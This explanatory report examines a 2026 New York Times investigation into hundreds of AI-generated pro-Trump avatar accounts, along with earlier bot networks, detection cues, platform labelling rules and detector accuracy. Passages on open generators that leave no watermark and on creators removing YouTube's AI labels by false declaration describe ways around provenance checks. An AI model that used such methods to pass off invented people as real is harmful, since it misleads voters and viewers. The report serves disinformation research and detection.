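# The New York Times investigation of 304 AI-generated pro-Trump TikTok accounts in 2026

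## Fake political supporters online before the investigation

In April 2026, a little over six months before the midterm elections, The New York Times reported that hundreds of accounts on TikTok, the short-video platform, were showing AI-generated people who praised President Donald Trump. Hsu (2026), in *Hundreds of Fake Pro-Trump Avatars Emerge on Social Media*, put the number at 304 or more and could not say who ran them. The operators' identity matters, but it cannot be determined from the videos alone. If a foreign government ran the accounts, they were interference in an American election. If a campaign or its contractors did, voters were watching political advertising without knowing who had paid for it. If the operators only wanted money, they were using Trump to attract viewers and would presumably drop him once another subject drew a bigger audience.

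### Terms, and how a short-video feed works

The fake people in the videos are AI avatars, which are lifelike AI-generated men and women who speak or pose in images and video. An account is a profile on a platform. One avatar can appear on many accounts, and an operator can give an account a new avatar while keeping its followers. A persona is the identity that an account claims, such as a soldier, a farm girl or a voter from Texas.

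Engagement means views, likes, comments, shares and follows, which platforms count and use in ranking posts. Some platforms also share revenue with popular posters. A spam account posts in bulk to gain engagement or money, whatever its subject. A content farm is a business that produces posts in bulk, for clients or for advertising and platform income. These categories overlap, since a content farm can run spam accounts with elaborate personas and can work for clients with political aims.

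On many social media services, new users begin by choosing whom to follow, so a profile without followers has almost no audience. TikTok's home screen is instead the For You feed, a stream of videos that an algorithm picks for each viewer, as Kaplan, Patel and colleagues note in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*. In rough outline, TikTok says the system collects signals about a viewer, such as the videos that person has watched, liked or shared, and about how other users behave. It uses these signals to estimate how likely the viewer is to interact with each video, and puts the videos with the highest scores in the feed. TikTok (2023) also lists comments, follows, captions, sounds and hashtags as inputs.

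A day-old account can reach thousands of strangers if its videos resemble ones they already like. A viewer who comments on a video of a patriotic soldier will probably see another like it.

### Text bots and stolen photographs, 2022 to 2024

Fake American Trump supporters appeared online before the AI tools that now generate them, more often as women than as men. Klepper (2023), in *A sprawling army of Twitter bots has spent the last few months*, reported for the Associated Press on three networks of automated accounts on Twitter, now X. Somebody had created them in huge batches in April, October and November 2022. Each account had a name and a photograph of its supposed owner. Jules Gross, an engineer at the Israeli firm Cyabra, exposed the networks after noticing that many accounts posting about national politicians had been created on the same day.

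Cyabra thought hundreds of thousands of accounts might be involved. It traced nearly three quarters of the negative posts about Nikki Haley, who was then challenging Trump for the Republican nomination, to fake accounts. Its analysts believed the networks probably came from inside the United States, but they could not identify who ran them. Few of the accounts had many followers. Samuel Woolley, a propaganda researcher at the University of Texas, said this hardly matters because most bots exist to spread a post to more people and make a candidate look more popular than he is.

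By 2024, large language models, the AI behind chatbots, were writing the posts. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) described 686 accounts on X that had published more than 130,000 posts since January of that year. The accounts had conservative personas, with biographies such as "Girl Mom :)" and profile pictures of Trump, Christian symbols, traditional families or simple cartoons. They posted only replies to real users, so they could get a few dozen views at a time without needing followers. They also chatted about baseball and hockey, probably as camouflage.

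The posts repeatedly revealed that a language model had written them. One reply to Senator Sherrod Brown identified its author as a language model trained by OpenAI. In June the operator switched to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions, and parts of the model's instructions began to appear in the posts, including a promise that kittens would not be harmed if it obeyed. By mid-September the posts had received only 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes in total.

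Linvill and Warren's reasoning is a useful model for narrowing down an operator's identity without a confession. The number of accounts and the technical skill seemed too great for a lone hobbyist. A foreign state seemed an unlikely operator because the targets included Republican primaries in Ohio and Arizona and a voter identification law in North Carolina. That left a domestic campaign as "possible, if not likely", but they could not identify the operator. DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) covers a similar discovery by the researcher Elise Thomas, who confirmed her suspicions about several dozen accounts by looking for posts in which the chatbot refused its task or identified itself as a chatbot.

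Graphika, a New York firm that tracks online networks, has followed an operation nicknamed Spamouflage since 2019 and attributes it with high confidence to actors linked to the Chinese state. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024) identified 15 accounts on X and one on TikTok that posed as Americans or as US-focused activists, mostly to disparage both parties. It also described a pro-Trump persona named Harlan, who was presented first as an army veteran in New York, then as a 29-year-old Trump supporter, and finally as a 31-year-old Republican influencer in Florida.

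Harlan's smiling face was probably AI-generated, and it helped the analysts because it had already appeared in a video linked to Spamouflage. The operator had also deleted an old post attacking a Chinese virologist whom Spamouflage regularly targets. One of Harlan's videos mocking President Joe Biden drew 1.5 million views on TikTok. His X account linked for a while to a TikTok profile for a "pure patriotic girl" named Abbey, but Graphika was less confident that this profile was part of the operation.

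Unlike Harlan, most of the accounts attracted little attention, Klepper reported in *China-linked 'Spamouflage' network of fake social media users mimics Americans* (2024). One had the biography "Broken English, brilliant brain, I love Trump."

The closest precedents for the 2026 avatars were 56 profiles on X that appeared to form a coordinated campaign for Trump. Polglase, Munsi and colleagues reported on them for CNN in August 2024, in *'My identity is stolen'*, working with the Centre for Information Resilience, a non-profit investigative group. All the profiles showed attractive young women and gave a location in the United States. Using reverse image searches, the investigators traced many of the photographs to 17 European fashion and beauty influencers, who had nothing to do with the campaign. Other faces appeared to be AI-generated.

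An account named "Luna", supposedly run by a 32-year-old woman from Wisconsin, had nearly 30,000 followers. It used photographs of Debbie Nederlof, an optician and part-time model in Trier, Germany, who told CNN that she did not "give a damn about Trump". In July 2024 the account's operator posted a beach photograph of Nederlof and asked followers to reply with a flag emoji if they would support Trump as president forever. About 54,000 people saw the post.

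Almost all of the accounts used the line "if you support Trump, I want to follow you", and the avatars of 2026 later spoke a close variant of it. Many of the photographs had been edited to add Trump slogans to plain clothing. Emily Horne, a former Twitter official who had investigated fake accounts, took this as a sign of sustained work by people, because editing individual images was hard to automate. She thought a hostile state might be responsible but could not confirm it. X took down most of the profiles in the day before CNN published, and nobody established who had run them.

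### X's location labels, November 2025

The next evidence came from X. On November 21, 2025, the company began adding an "About this account" page to profiles, according to Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025). The page showed the account's country or region, the date it joined and any username changes.

Readers immediately checked the accounts that supported Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement. Ortutay (2025), in *Elon Musk might have just accidentally revealed that a lot of MAGA*, reported that many popular ones belonged to people in South Asia, Africa and Eastern Europe. According to NPR's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (Michigan Public, 2025), X's location label placed @MAGANationX, a self-described "Patriot Voice for We The People", in Eastern Europe and @American in Pakistan. It also placed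 an Ivanka Trump fan account, which had nearly a million followers, in Nigeria.

Benjamin Strick, who had led the Centre for Information Resilience's side of the 2024 investigation, later found several more accounts of women who did not exist, all presented as Trump supporters. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) reports that X placed the accounts in Thailand.

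The Insider's *Networks of MAGA bots posing as Americans and featuring AI errors* reports that a project named Bot Blocker found five groups of MAGA accounts run from Southeast Asia. The largest group had more than 200 members and was based in Vietnam, although almost all of its members claimed to live in Boston, and many shared a birth date. Some posts switched from English to Vietnamese or Burmese, or still contained parts of a chatbot's reply to its user. The project also found more than 200 accounts posing as young women who supported Trump, with photographs of the same models and actresses on several profiles. Their posts asked readers to like or comment if they loved their country, their family and Jesus.

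The labels are weak evidence on their own. A virtual private network can disguise a user's location by routing the connection through another country, and ordinary travel can change the location shown. Three NBC journalists found that X had placed them in countries they had only visited. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, promised that the labels would be 99.99% accurate after an update, but Ortutay could not check that figure. Soon after launching the labels, X removed the information on where users had created their accounts, which Bier conceded was unreliable for older accounts. Some users also forged screenshots to make American accounts look foreign.

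Darren Linvill of Clemson University, co-author of the 2024 bot study, told NPR that the labels work best as extra evidence about accounts already under suspicion. He gave the example of supposed Scottish independence supporters whom he had long suspected of being Iranian. One of them turned out to have connected through an Iranian version of the app.

The coordinated networks that Bot Blocker found are more convincing evidence than any single label, because the birth dates, copied biographies and language slips all support the same conclusion. But even a correct location doesn't show whether somebody in Vietnam is posting for platform income or for a client elsewhere. The researchers NPR interviewed thought income was more likely. Renée DiResta of Georgetown University thought the motive was largely financial. NPR's reporters recalled a precedent from around the 2016 election, when teenagers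 in Macedonia made money from Facebook pages and groups for Trump supporters. Linvill noted that an influencer who seems to live in the United States earns more than one who is openly Indian or Russian. In most cases, he said, it was probably just "people engaging in capitalism". DiResta added that most influencers in American politics are still real people who live in the United States.

### What generated video changed

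Someone who runs a fake account with stolen photographs can use only what the victim has posted and can't show the victim speaking scripted lines. A reverse image search can also lead back to the person in the photographs, such as a woman in Trier. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told Klepper in 2023 that fake people and fake videos would come next.

By early 2026, the work that Horne had found so hard to automate in 2024 was routine. Sam Gregory, a deepfake researcher who runs the video-advocacy group Witness, told The Washington Post that creators could now keep an invented character consistent across many photographs and videos and place it beside real public figures. Such an avatar has no original for anyone to find. It can also speak in any voice the operator chooses and change from a uniform to a cowboy hat, without anyone having to edit a slogan onto a T-shirt.

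Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder of the AI advertising company Doublespeed, estimated for Hsu that each post with a pro-Trump avatar cost about $1 to $3 to generate. Lakhani sells synthetic influencers, so he should know the prices, but he also has a reason to make the technology sound cheap. If he is roughly right, a hundred videos would cost no more than a few hundred dollars, which almost anyone with a phone and a plan to make the money back could afford.

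### Jessica Foster

The best documented of these avatars before the Times investigation was Jessica Foster, who was presented on Meta's Instagram as a blonde, blue-eyed US Army soldier. The Washington Post's investigation, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI*, dates her first video to Thanksgiving 2025. In it, she stood under an American flag in a tight shirt, and the caption asked for a comment from every "straight guy that likes a American army girl." Diaz (2026), in *The most popular MAGA influencer you've never heard of is an AI*, says the profile started later, on December 14. It had more than a million followers by mid-March.

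More than 50 photographs and videos followed the first. They showed Foster walking on a tarmac with Trump on the first day of the American strikes on Iran, meeting Melania Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky, Vladimir Putin and the footballer Lionel Messi, holding the captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and invading Greenland. Others showed her having pillow fights with other female soldiers and sitting in an office without her shoes. The operator tied many of the images to that week's news. Gregory thought this set Foster apart from the many other beautiful women online, real and fake, because it put her so close to power.

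The images contained many mistakes. The name tape on her uniform read "JESSICA", where the Army puts a surname. Her insignia variously identified her as a staff sergeant, a Ranger school graduate and a one-star general. She gave a speech to the "Border of Peace Conference", a garbled version of Trump's Board of Peace. The Daily Beast noticed that her Super Bowl images showed the Kansas City Chiefs, who had not reached the playoffs. An Army spokeswoman told the Post that officials could find no record of her. The account carried no notice that the images were AI-generated.

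None of this slowed the account much. The posts collected more than 100,000 comments, many from accounts with men in their profile pictures. Some commenters called her a fake, but many more complimented her or sent heart-eyed emojis, and one user asked why she never replied. The verified account of a Brazilian transport official liked most of her photographs and called her "linda" (beautiful).

The political posts, which were free to view on Instagram, were meant to lead people to a link on the profile. It went to OnlyFans, a subscription site popular with makers of pornography, where "jessicanextdoor" sold pictures of feet and some of those viewers became paying customers. The biography promised that she answered every message, but asked for patience "since I'm not a robot haha". According to Diaz, tips on a single OnlyFans post could exceed $100.

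The account was exposed in stages. Military veterans and commenters on Free Republic, a conservative forum, had spotted the name tape. The Spanish sports press covered the account after it posted a fake picture of Foster with Trump and Messi at a White House reception for Messi's team, Inter Miami. Diaz found her through that coverage, and his article appeared in Fast Company on March 11, 2026.

Two days later, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) published a briefing, *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving*, in Indicator, their publication on digital deception. They had found ten accounts, including Foster's, that used invented women and fake celebrity photographs to steer men towards paid adult content. The accounts had nearly three million followers in total. Two of the others featured invented policewomen who appeared to have met Leonardo DiCaprio.

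An OnlyFans spokesperson first told Indicator that Foster's account belonged to a creator whose identity the site had verified, which suggests that a real woman was involved. The pictures on OnlyFans also appeared to show a real woman, with her face hidden. But a spokesperson later told the Post that the site had removed the account for breaking its rules, which require every creator to be a verified human adult. NDTV, retelling the Post's story, went further and said the reason was a failure to verify the creator.

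The two answers may not conflict. According to Diaz, OnlyFans requires AI-generated material to resemble the verified person behind the account and carry an AI tag, so a verified woman could still have broken the rules by making money from an invented face. OnlyFans has not said which rule it applied, and it did not name her.

The operator moved to Fanvue, a smaller competitor that allows AI models and labels them. When the Post asked for comment, the operator did not answer but put up a new picture of Foster on a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz. Instagram removed the account the next day, March 19, according to La Sicilia. Meta confirmed that the account had broken the platform's policies, according to Politis' *AI-Generated 'MAGA Soldier' Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*. Other accounts with the same images soon appeared.

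The Foster case is the strongest evidence from before April 2026 that someone could build a huge pro-Trump following purely to sell something, but it is only one case, and the operator remains anonymous. Joan Donovan of Boston University, who studies media manipulation, warned that whoever owns such an audience can later use it for propaganda: "We don't even know if selling feet pics is Jessica Foster's final form." The technique had already spread elsewhere. While the Post was reporting on Foster, hundreds of AI-generated videos were circulating that showed Iranian women soldiers and pilots cheering on their country's armed forces, even though Iran bars women from combat.

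### Trump's repost of a platinum blonde avatar

Hsu reported that Trump had already reposted content from at least one of the accounts in the Times investigation. That account used a platinum blonde AI avatar, which made unfounded claims about Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California.

The repost seems to date from the night of Wednesday, January 28, 2026, when Trump posted 56 times in one hour on Truth Social, his own platform, according to Newsom's press office. The Daily Beast's *Newsom Mocks Trump, 79, Over Utterly Deranged Posting Spree* describes one of the clips as an AI-generated blonde newscaster who claimed that Newsom was being "pushed to resign" over drug money and Mexican cartels. The article doesn't name the account, so only the description links the clip to the avatar in the Times.

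The same spree included a video falsely reporting that Walmart was closing more than 250 stores in California because of a $22 minimum wage. Dale checked the claim for CNN in *Trump twice promotes phony claim that Walmart is closing 250 California stores*. Walmart denied it, and the state's minimum wage is $16.90. The video came from a YouTube account full of similar attacks on Newsom, almost all of which were gone by the next morning. Tani (2026) later identified the account as @MeganWright62 in *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia*, which describes a growing number of AI "news" channels about Democratic-run states. Nothing published connects that channel with the blonde avatar on TikTok, and they may well have had different operators.

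The avatar had more than 51,000 followers on TikTok when Hsu wrote about her. Her first two posts went up on January 15, so if the newscaster clip was hers, it reached the president's feed about two weeks after the account started posting. She spoke with a heavy foreign accent in those first two posts but had an American one by the next day. An operator with a voice generator may only have had to change a setting. Someone evidently thought the first accent was a mistake and corrected it, but it is weak evidence of where the operator lived, since such software can produce any number of accents.

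## January to April 2026: how the Times found and counted the accounts

The New York Times began tracking AI-generated, pro-Trump TikTok posts in January 2026, the same month the platinum blonde avatar began posting. Hsu's article, published online on April 17 and in print the next day on page 6 of Section B, reported that the newspaper had found at least 304 accounts that shared such posts. Some of those accounts had already disappeared.

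Tracking of the 304 accounts began in January, but the accounts may be older. Hsu wrote that it was difficult to tell when or where they began, and that the first visible video on nearly all of them was from within the past year, so the earliest of those videos could date from the spring of 2025. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* says that hundreds of accounts "have popped up" and puts the 304 at "since January", which could be read as meaning that all 304 were created in about three months.

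An account may be much older than anything visible on its page, because an operator can delete old videos or take over an account that somebody else built up. The newspaper found one account in early February, just after its first post. Hsu gave no starting dates for most of the others.

### The accounts that GRAIL and Alethea added

Hsu also reported two smaller counts from outside researchers. Researchers at Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) identified another dozen accounts on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Eric Nelson, an investigations analyst at the company Alethea, found nine on YouTube.

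GRAIL is a non-profit research centre in Purdue's political science department. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff started it in 2022, according to Purdue University's *GRAIL joins AISIC*. Its researchers keep the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, a public collection of fake political images and videos posted online. In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) counted 1,059 deepfake videos in the database.

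Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, collect examples by starting from news reports about a prominent fake and following the links to other articles and posts, a method known as snowball sampling. Coders record by hand who made and shared each item, where they can tell, and how many views, likes, comments and shares it drew. They note whether the sharer presented it as real and whether it has a watermark, a label or visible flaws such as extra fingers or blurred faces. They also judge its purpose, from satire to political interference, which Walker and colleagues admit involves some guesswork.

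The database covers fakes that comment on prominent politicians as well as fakes that show them, so an invented farm girl praising Trump would qualify, though she would be an odd fit. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) sorted 70 deepfakes from the 2024 presidential election by whether they looked realistic and whether they flattered their subject. About 78% were plainly unrealistic, and only about 10% were both realistic and flattering. The 2026 avatars most resemble that 10%, but their operators invented a supporter instead of faking the politician.

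In its own post about the investigation, Alethea wrote that it had identified "several additional" YouTube accounts, but did not name them. Nelson told Hsu that this was the first time he had seen something like it. Alethea sells protection against digital threats, so it has a commercial reason to find them striking, though nine accounts is a modest claim.

The three counts add up to about 325 accounts, more than nine in ten of them on TikTok. That share mostly reflects where people looked, since the Times tracked TikTok posts for months and nobody has described an equally long search of Facebook or YouTube.

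### How to recognise a generated video

Hsu mentions warped American flags among the signs that a video was AI-generated. Flags are useful to check because everyone knows what they should look like, and a generator that gets a face right can still bend the stripes in a way cloth couldn't. Speech was another sign. In one week that spring, ten accounts posted videos of women in military fatigues who spoke almost the same line with the same unnatural cadence. A real person might pause mid-phrase, but ten real women would be unlikely to all do it in the same way.

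Comparing videos in this way is more reliable than examining a single one. Heavy compression can distort a flag in a real video, and a beauty filter can make a real face look artificial. An innocent explanation is much less likely when the same face appears under several names, or when the woman in one account's videos changes from a brunette to a blonde with blue eyes.

The bad English in the captions is poor evidence of AI. Chatbots usually spell correctly, so whoever wrote "presidont" was probably typing.

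Because the Times searched for mistakes, it could also have entirely missed a careful operator whose videos had clean flags and natural speech. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that teaches people what AI can do, called AI-generated content of this kind "increasingly difficult to detect, especially when made by sophisticated operators" in The Star's *Fervent and fake*, an Agence France-Presse (AFP) story from May 2026.

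### Linked accounts and the question of a single network

Many of the 304 accounts were "clearly linked", in Hsu's words. Several clusters shared identical language, images, profile pictures and sound effects, and several accounts followed one another. The same characters also appeared on multiple accounts, including a blonde with braids and a billowy dress on a farm at sunset, a woman in a purple top in a wheelchair, and a Black woman in aviator sunglasses and a red MAGA hat.

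Shared mistakes are probably the best of this evidence. At least 13 accounts had the same ungrammatical biography, with "Of" where the writer presumably meant "If". Strangers might independently write that they are proud Republicans, but 13 of them would not make the same mistake, so somebody copied the text.

Accounts with different owners can still post the same material, though. TikTok users can reuse the sound from another person's video, and anyone can download a clip and repost it. Accounts with Jessica Foster's images appeared soon after Instagram removed the original account, and there is no evidence that the same person ran them all. Two customers of one avatar-making service might also get the same stock character. The follows are even weaker evidence of a common owner, because accounts that promise to follow any Trump supporter will eventually follow each other.

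"Several linked clusters" is a weaker claim than "one network of 304". In a single network, any two accounts would be connected, either directly by a shared face, biography or sound effect, or through a chain of accounts with such links. Hsu described several groups of linked accounts. She wrote that "many" of the accounts were linked, which leaves others with no reported link. The groups might have had different operators, or one operator might have kept them apart on purpose.

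Alethea's post goes further than the Times did by calling the accounts a network ("the network already surfaced by the Times"). The difference matters to anyone trying to find out who was responsible, because tracing the farm girl to a seller of hair removal cream would reveal very little about who was behind the woman in the wheelchair.

### The missing labels

None of the accounts the Times reviewed disclosed that the people in their videos were AI-generated, so reporters couldn't search for an AI label and had to recognise the avatars by eye, as viewers did. TikTok, Meta and YouTube all had rules in 2026 that should have resulted in labels on videos like these.

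TikTok's guidelines at the time required creators to label AI content that showed realistic-looking people or scenes, according to the company's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which it filed with the state's attorney general on April 1. Creators could use TikTok's AI label or add a clear caption, watermark or sticker. Cartoon styles and generic text-to-speech voices needed no label. If a creator left the label off, TikTok could remove the post, restrict it or add a label itself, depending on the harm the post might cause.

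Even a labelled account could break the same guidelines, which banned "pretending to be a fake person or organization with the goal of misleading people". They also kept realistic posts about public matters out of the For You feed if the posts might mislead viewers and TikTok had not yet confirmed that they were AI-generated. The labelling rule was still in the guidelines dated September 24, 2026, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*.

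Meta had a narrower rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It could require labels on photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, and it warned of penalties for omitting them. The rule exempted still images, so Foster's videos needed a label on Instagram but her photographs with Trump and Messi did not, however real they looked.

YouTube required creators to disclose realistic scenes that never happened, according to its *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*. The label normally appeared in the expanded description, which viewers had to open to see. Videos on sensitive subjects such as elections might also get a more prominent label on the player. YouTube could add a label if the creator had not, and could penalise repeat offenders by removing videos or cutting off their advertising income.

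All these rules depend first on uploaders honestly disclosing that a video is AI-generated. An operator who wants lonely men to believe that a blonde soldier is real has no reason to disclose it.

### How automatic labels work and where they fail

Platforms can label a post without the uploader's help if they can read a mark that the software that made the file left in it. The main standard for these marks is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It attaches metadata that records how a file was made or edited.

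TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) says that labels of this kind may disappear when someone edits a video elsewhere or uploads it again. TikTok's solution was an invisible watermark that only TikTok can read. But the company planned to add it only to videos made with its own AI tools and videos uploaded with Content Credentials, so AI videos made elsewhere and uploaded without those credentials would not get the watermark.

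Many videos carry no mark that a platform could look for, because open video generators, which anyone can download, don't add one. Cakiroglu and colleagues note that these generators run on a single consumer graphics card. Commercial services mark their videos and block many requests for real politicians, but blocking those requests does little to stop videos of invented people, such as a farm girl.

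Meta acknowledges on its help page that some AI content lacks the information needed to identify it. The company told Hsu much the same thing, adding that the problem grows as the technology changes.

TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025. By July 2026 the figure was more than 3 billion, according to ChannelX (2026). Nobody can calculate a success rate from these totals without knowing how many AI videos TikTok missed.

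The alternative is software that judges the video itself. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested published detectors on 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians, mixed with 2,632 real clips of speeches, protests, briefings and legislatures. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

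The published detectors scored between 0.448 and 0.781, so the worst did slightly worse than guessing. They also flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real clips as fake, though the target was 5%. The researchers' new detector scored 0.941, which suggests better tools are possible.

If one political clip in a hundred is generated, the detector's 10.6% false-alarm rate means it would wrongly flag about 1,050 of the 9,900 real clips in every 10,000. Even if it also caught all 100 fakes, more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. A platform that removed pro-Trump videos on that basis would mostly be removing videos by real Trump supporters.

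Detectors have also struggled with fakes that people actually posted. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested them on 232 images and 173 videos from GRAIL's database in *Fit for Purpose?*. The best video result from any academic or government detector was an AUC of about 0.74. Paid tools generally did better, but most detectors did markedly worse on video than on images. About three quarters of the videos lasted less than a minute, and most were low resolution, partly because platforms compress uploads. Avatar clips on TikTok are likely to be just as short and compressed.

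Lin and colleagues also warn that labels can backfire, because viewers may come to trust whatever has no label. With billions of labelled videos on TikTok, an unlabelled video of an AI-generated soldier might look more real than it would if the platform had no labels.

Neither test covered TikTok's internal systems, which can use more information than the picture alone. In its California filing, TikTok describes software that compares new posts with ones that have already broken the rules, checks audio clips against a bank of earlier violations, and looks for accounts that behave like bots. It also sends some heavily viewed videos to human moderators. The Times also relied partly on repeated images and sounds to find the accounts. But comparing posts with known violations works only after someone has judged the first video to be a violation, and the avatars' videos may have looked like ordinary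 patriotic posts.

YouTube changed how it labels AI videos a few weeks after the Times article, though it did not link the change to the article. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) announced that from May its systems would look for significant photorealistic AI use and label it when the creator had not. YouTube also moved the label somewhere more visible, below the player on long videos and over the picture on short ones.

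According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, creators can usually remove an automatic label by declaring that they did not use AI. They cannot do so if the video was made with YouTube's own AI tools, contains C2PA metadata, or was labeled after a manual review. An operator using another company's generator that adds no C2PA metadata could therefore remove the label by lying, at least until a reviewer labeled the video.

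### How far to trust the count

The Times did not publish a list of the 304 accounts or a full description of its method, so outsiders cannot repeat the search, check the doubtful cases or work out how large the clusters were. The exception is TikTok, which reviewed the accounts and said it was removing them.

The figure of 304 is a running total from about three months of tracking. Some accounts vanished during that time, so fewer than 304 may have been online at any one time. The Times wrote "at least" because its reporters knew they might have missed some. The accounts could have been run by anywhere from a handful of operators to a few hundred.

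It would be useful to know how many accounts the Times missed, and there is a standard way to estimate this from two separate searches. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the first catch is n₁, the second is n₂, and m fish appear in both, the total is roughly

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If GRAIL had independently found 30 pro-Trump avatar accounts on TikTok, and 15 of them were already among the Times's 304, the estimated total would be 304 × 30 / 15, or 608. If only three had been on both lists, the estimate would be 3,040. A small overlap means that both searches probably found only a small share of the accounts.

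No one has published how much the counts overlap. Hsu reported that GRAIL had found "another dozen" accounts, presumably excluding any the Times already had, but she did not say how many were on TikTok. Alethea's nine accounts were on YouTube, so they don't count toward a TikTok total.

The estimate would be unreliable even if the missing numbers were available. The method assumes that every account is equally likely to turn up in a search, but both teams were more likely to find popular ones. That would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. For now, 304 is a minimum for one platform, and there is no sound way to estimate a total from it.

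### Were there left-leaning equivalents?

Neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found any similar left-leaning networks, Hsu wrote. This is limited evidence that none existed, because the newspaper set out to track posts that promoted Trump's movement, and Hsu did not say how, or for how long, anyone had looked for Democratic avatars. TikTok's feed could have made the imbalance worse, because it will probably show more MAGA avatars to someone who spends weeks watching them.

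A month later, AFP reported that the pro-Trump influencers were competing for attention with anti-Trump AI accounts. The Star's example is a Facebook page with pictures of Trump in grubby clothes, riding a tricycle down a street full of rubbish or running from a mob carrying swords. Wack and colleagues call such pictures "foefakes", meaning obviously unreal images that mock an opponent. Foefakes made up about 35% of their 2024 sample.

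The page doesn't contradict Hsu, because its pictures mock a real politician and contain no invented Democratic voters, and AFP did not link it to any other account. AFP did not describe a true counterpart, which would be a set of accounts with realistic, made-up people who posed as ordinary Democrats and shared faces or scripts.

If the difference is real, the audience may partly explain it. Researchers told Hsu that Trump and his circle had already accustomed conservative voters to memes, influencers and deepfakes, so an operator seeking people who would respond to an AI avatar might reasonably have started with those voters.

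## Shared scripts and changing faces in the videos

Hsu began her article with three nearly identical TikTok videos. In one, a blonde films herself with a group of women at a racetrack and says, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." A brunette says the same line with a group at a stadium, and a redhead says it with a group at a basketball court. All three posts have the caption "I'm new here and love God, America,and Trump!!", with no space after the second comma.

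Avatars on different accounts speak the same script, word for word or nearly so. Whoever made the videos also kept the caption, including its typing error, and the general scene of a woman out with a group at a sports venue, changing only the woman's looks and the venue. A woman who offers friendship is more convincing if she seems to have friends already, and "I'm new here" explains why an account has no history. The wording doesn't depend on the speaker or that week's events, so it would work just as well on another account.

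In other videos the claimed identity changed too. The Rickey Smiley Morning Show's *A.I.-Generated Fake Influencers Are Pushing Pro-Trump Messaging*, an article on an American radio programme's website, describes a Black woman in a military uniform, a Black man in a work uniform and an older Black woman who all recited the same line daring Trump supporters from every state to comment. Three real people might share an opinion, but they would be unlikely to express it in exactly the same words.

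The ten accounts with women in fatigues, whose identical cadence was one of the signs of AI, used a line that Hsu transcribed as "If this offends — you good — keep scrolling". The intended line was presumably "If this offends you, good. Keep scrolling." Voice generators take many of their pauses from punctuation, so a misplaced comma in a script pasted ten times could have caused the same misplaced pauses in all ten accounts. The operator could also have made a single recording and used it with ten faces. Either way, nobody corrected the mistake, which is obvious on a first listen.

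### Recurring characters, costumes and subjects

The recurring farm girl, the woman in the wheelchair and the Black woman in the red hat and sunglasses are easy to recognise, even on a phone. Hsu did not say how many accounts each appeared on. Together, the three characters make Trump's support look broader than a set of similar blonde women would, which may have been deliberate.

The hat and sunglasses could also have a practical use. KQED's podcast episode *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1* interviews a 22-year-old medical student in India, who goes by "Sam" and created a different AI persona, a Trump-supporting nurse on Instagram. Sam said his image generator made mistakes with hair and eyes, so he gave the nurse a MAGA cap and sunglasses to cover them. She wore the sunglasses indoors and at night. Nobody has connected Sam with the 304 accounts, and red hats and sunglasses are also common at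 Trump rallies.

Many avatars wore military uniforms or dressed as immigration agents, "as if trying to capitalize on recent conflicts", in Hsu's words. A uniform establishes a persona before the avatar speaks, so the operator has less of a life story to invent. Other avatars wore swimsuits. The Star describes a TikTok video of a teenage girl on a beach, with an American flag behind her and the words "Trump is the future of America" on the screen. In an Instagram clip set to the Village People's "YMCA", a self-described patriot says she "came out of the closet as a Trump supporter".

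Other operators also used fake soldiers. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, examined at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Their fake military videos had 29.6 million views in total. An account often used one type of background and one script for its videos, and often showed only men or only women. In one clip, a woman standing in snow and ice tells her parents that she is holding her ground "for the safety of the American people". In another, from April 12, a woman uses the same phrase and tells her father that it is almost Christmas. Someone had probably reused a script written for winter. These accounts may have no connection to the 304, but they also reused scripts with different people.

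The avatars in the Times investigation talked about the war in Iran, abortion and the Puerto Rican singer Bad Bunny, whose booking for the Super Bowl half-time show had angered many conservatives. They also attacked the "radical left" and praised "America First". A line such as "you just made a friend" could be reused for much longer than a video about Bad Bunny, which would be out of date within weeks. Some accounts also posted AI-generated content about entertainment, sports and religion.

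Operators also reused text on the profile pages. At least 13 accounts shared the biography "Republican&Proud Of you support Trump let me know", followed by American flags and red, white and blue hearts. Operators copied the mistake without correcting it, as they did with the caption on the "made a friend" videos.

### The account that changed its avatar six times

The faces also changed within a single account. The Times began following one account in early February, right after it started posting, when its avatar was a brunette with brown eyes sitting in a car. When Hsu's article appeared in mid-April, the account had posted 37 videos and the avatar had changed six times, with her hair turning blond and her eyes turning blue.

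Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, GRAIL's co-director, told Hsu that some accounts might be making tiny changes to their avatars to target certain audiences. This could work even within one account, because TikTok's feed selects individual videos for each viewer, so the brunette and the blonde might reach mostly different people. Anyone who opened the profile could compare them, though, and the change in the eyes would be harder to explain than the change in hair color, since real women dye their hair.

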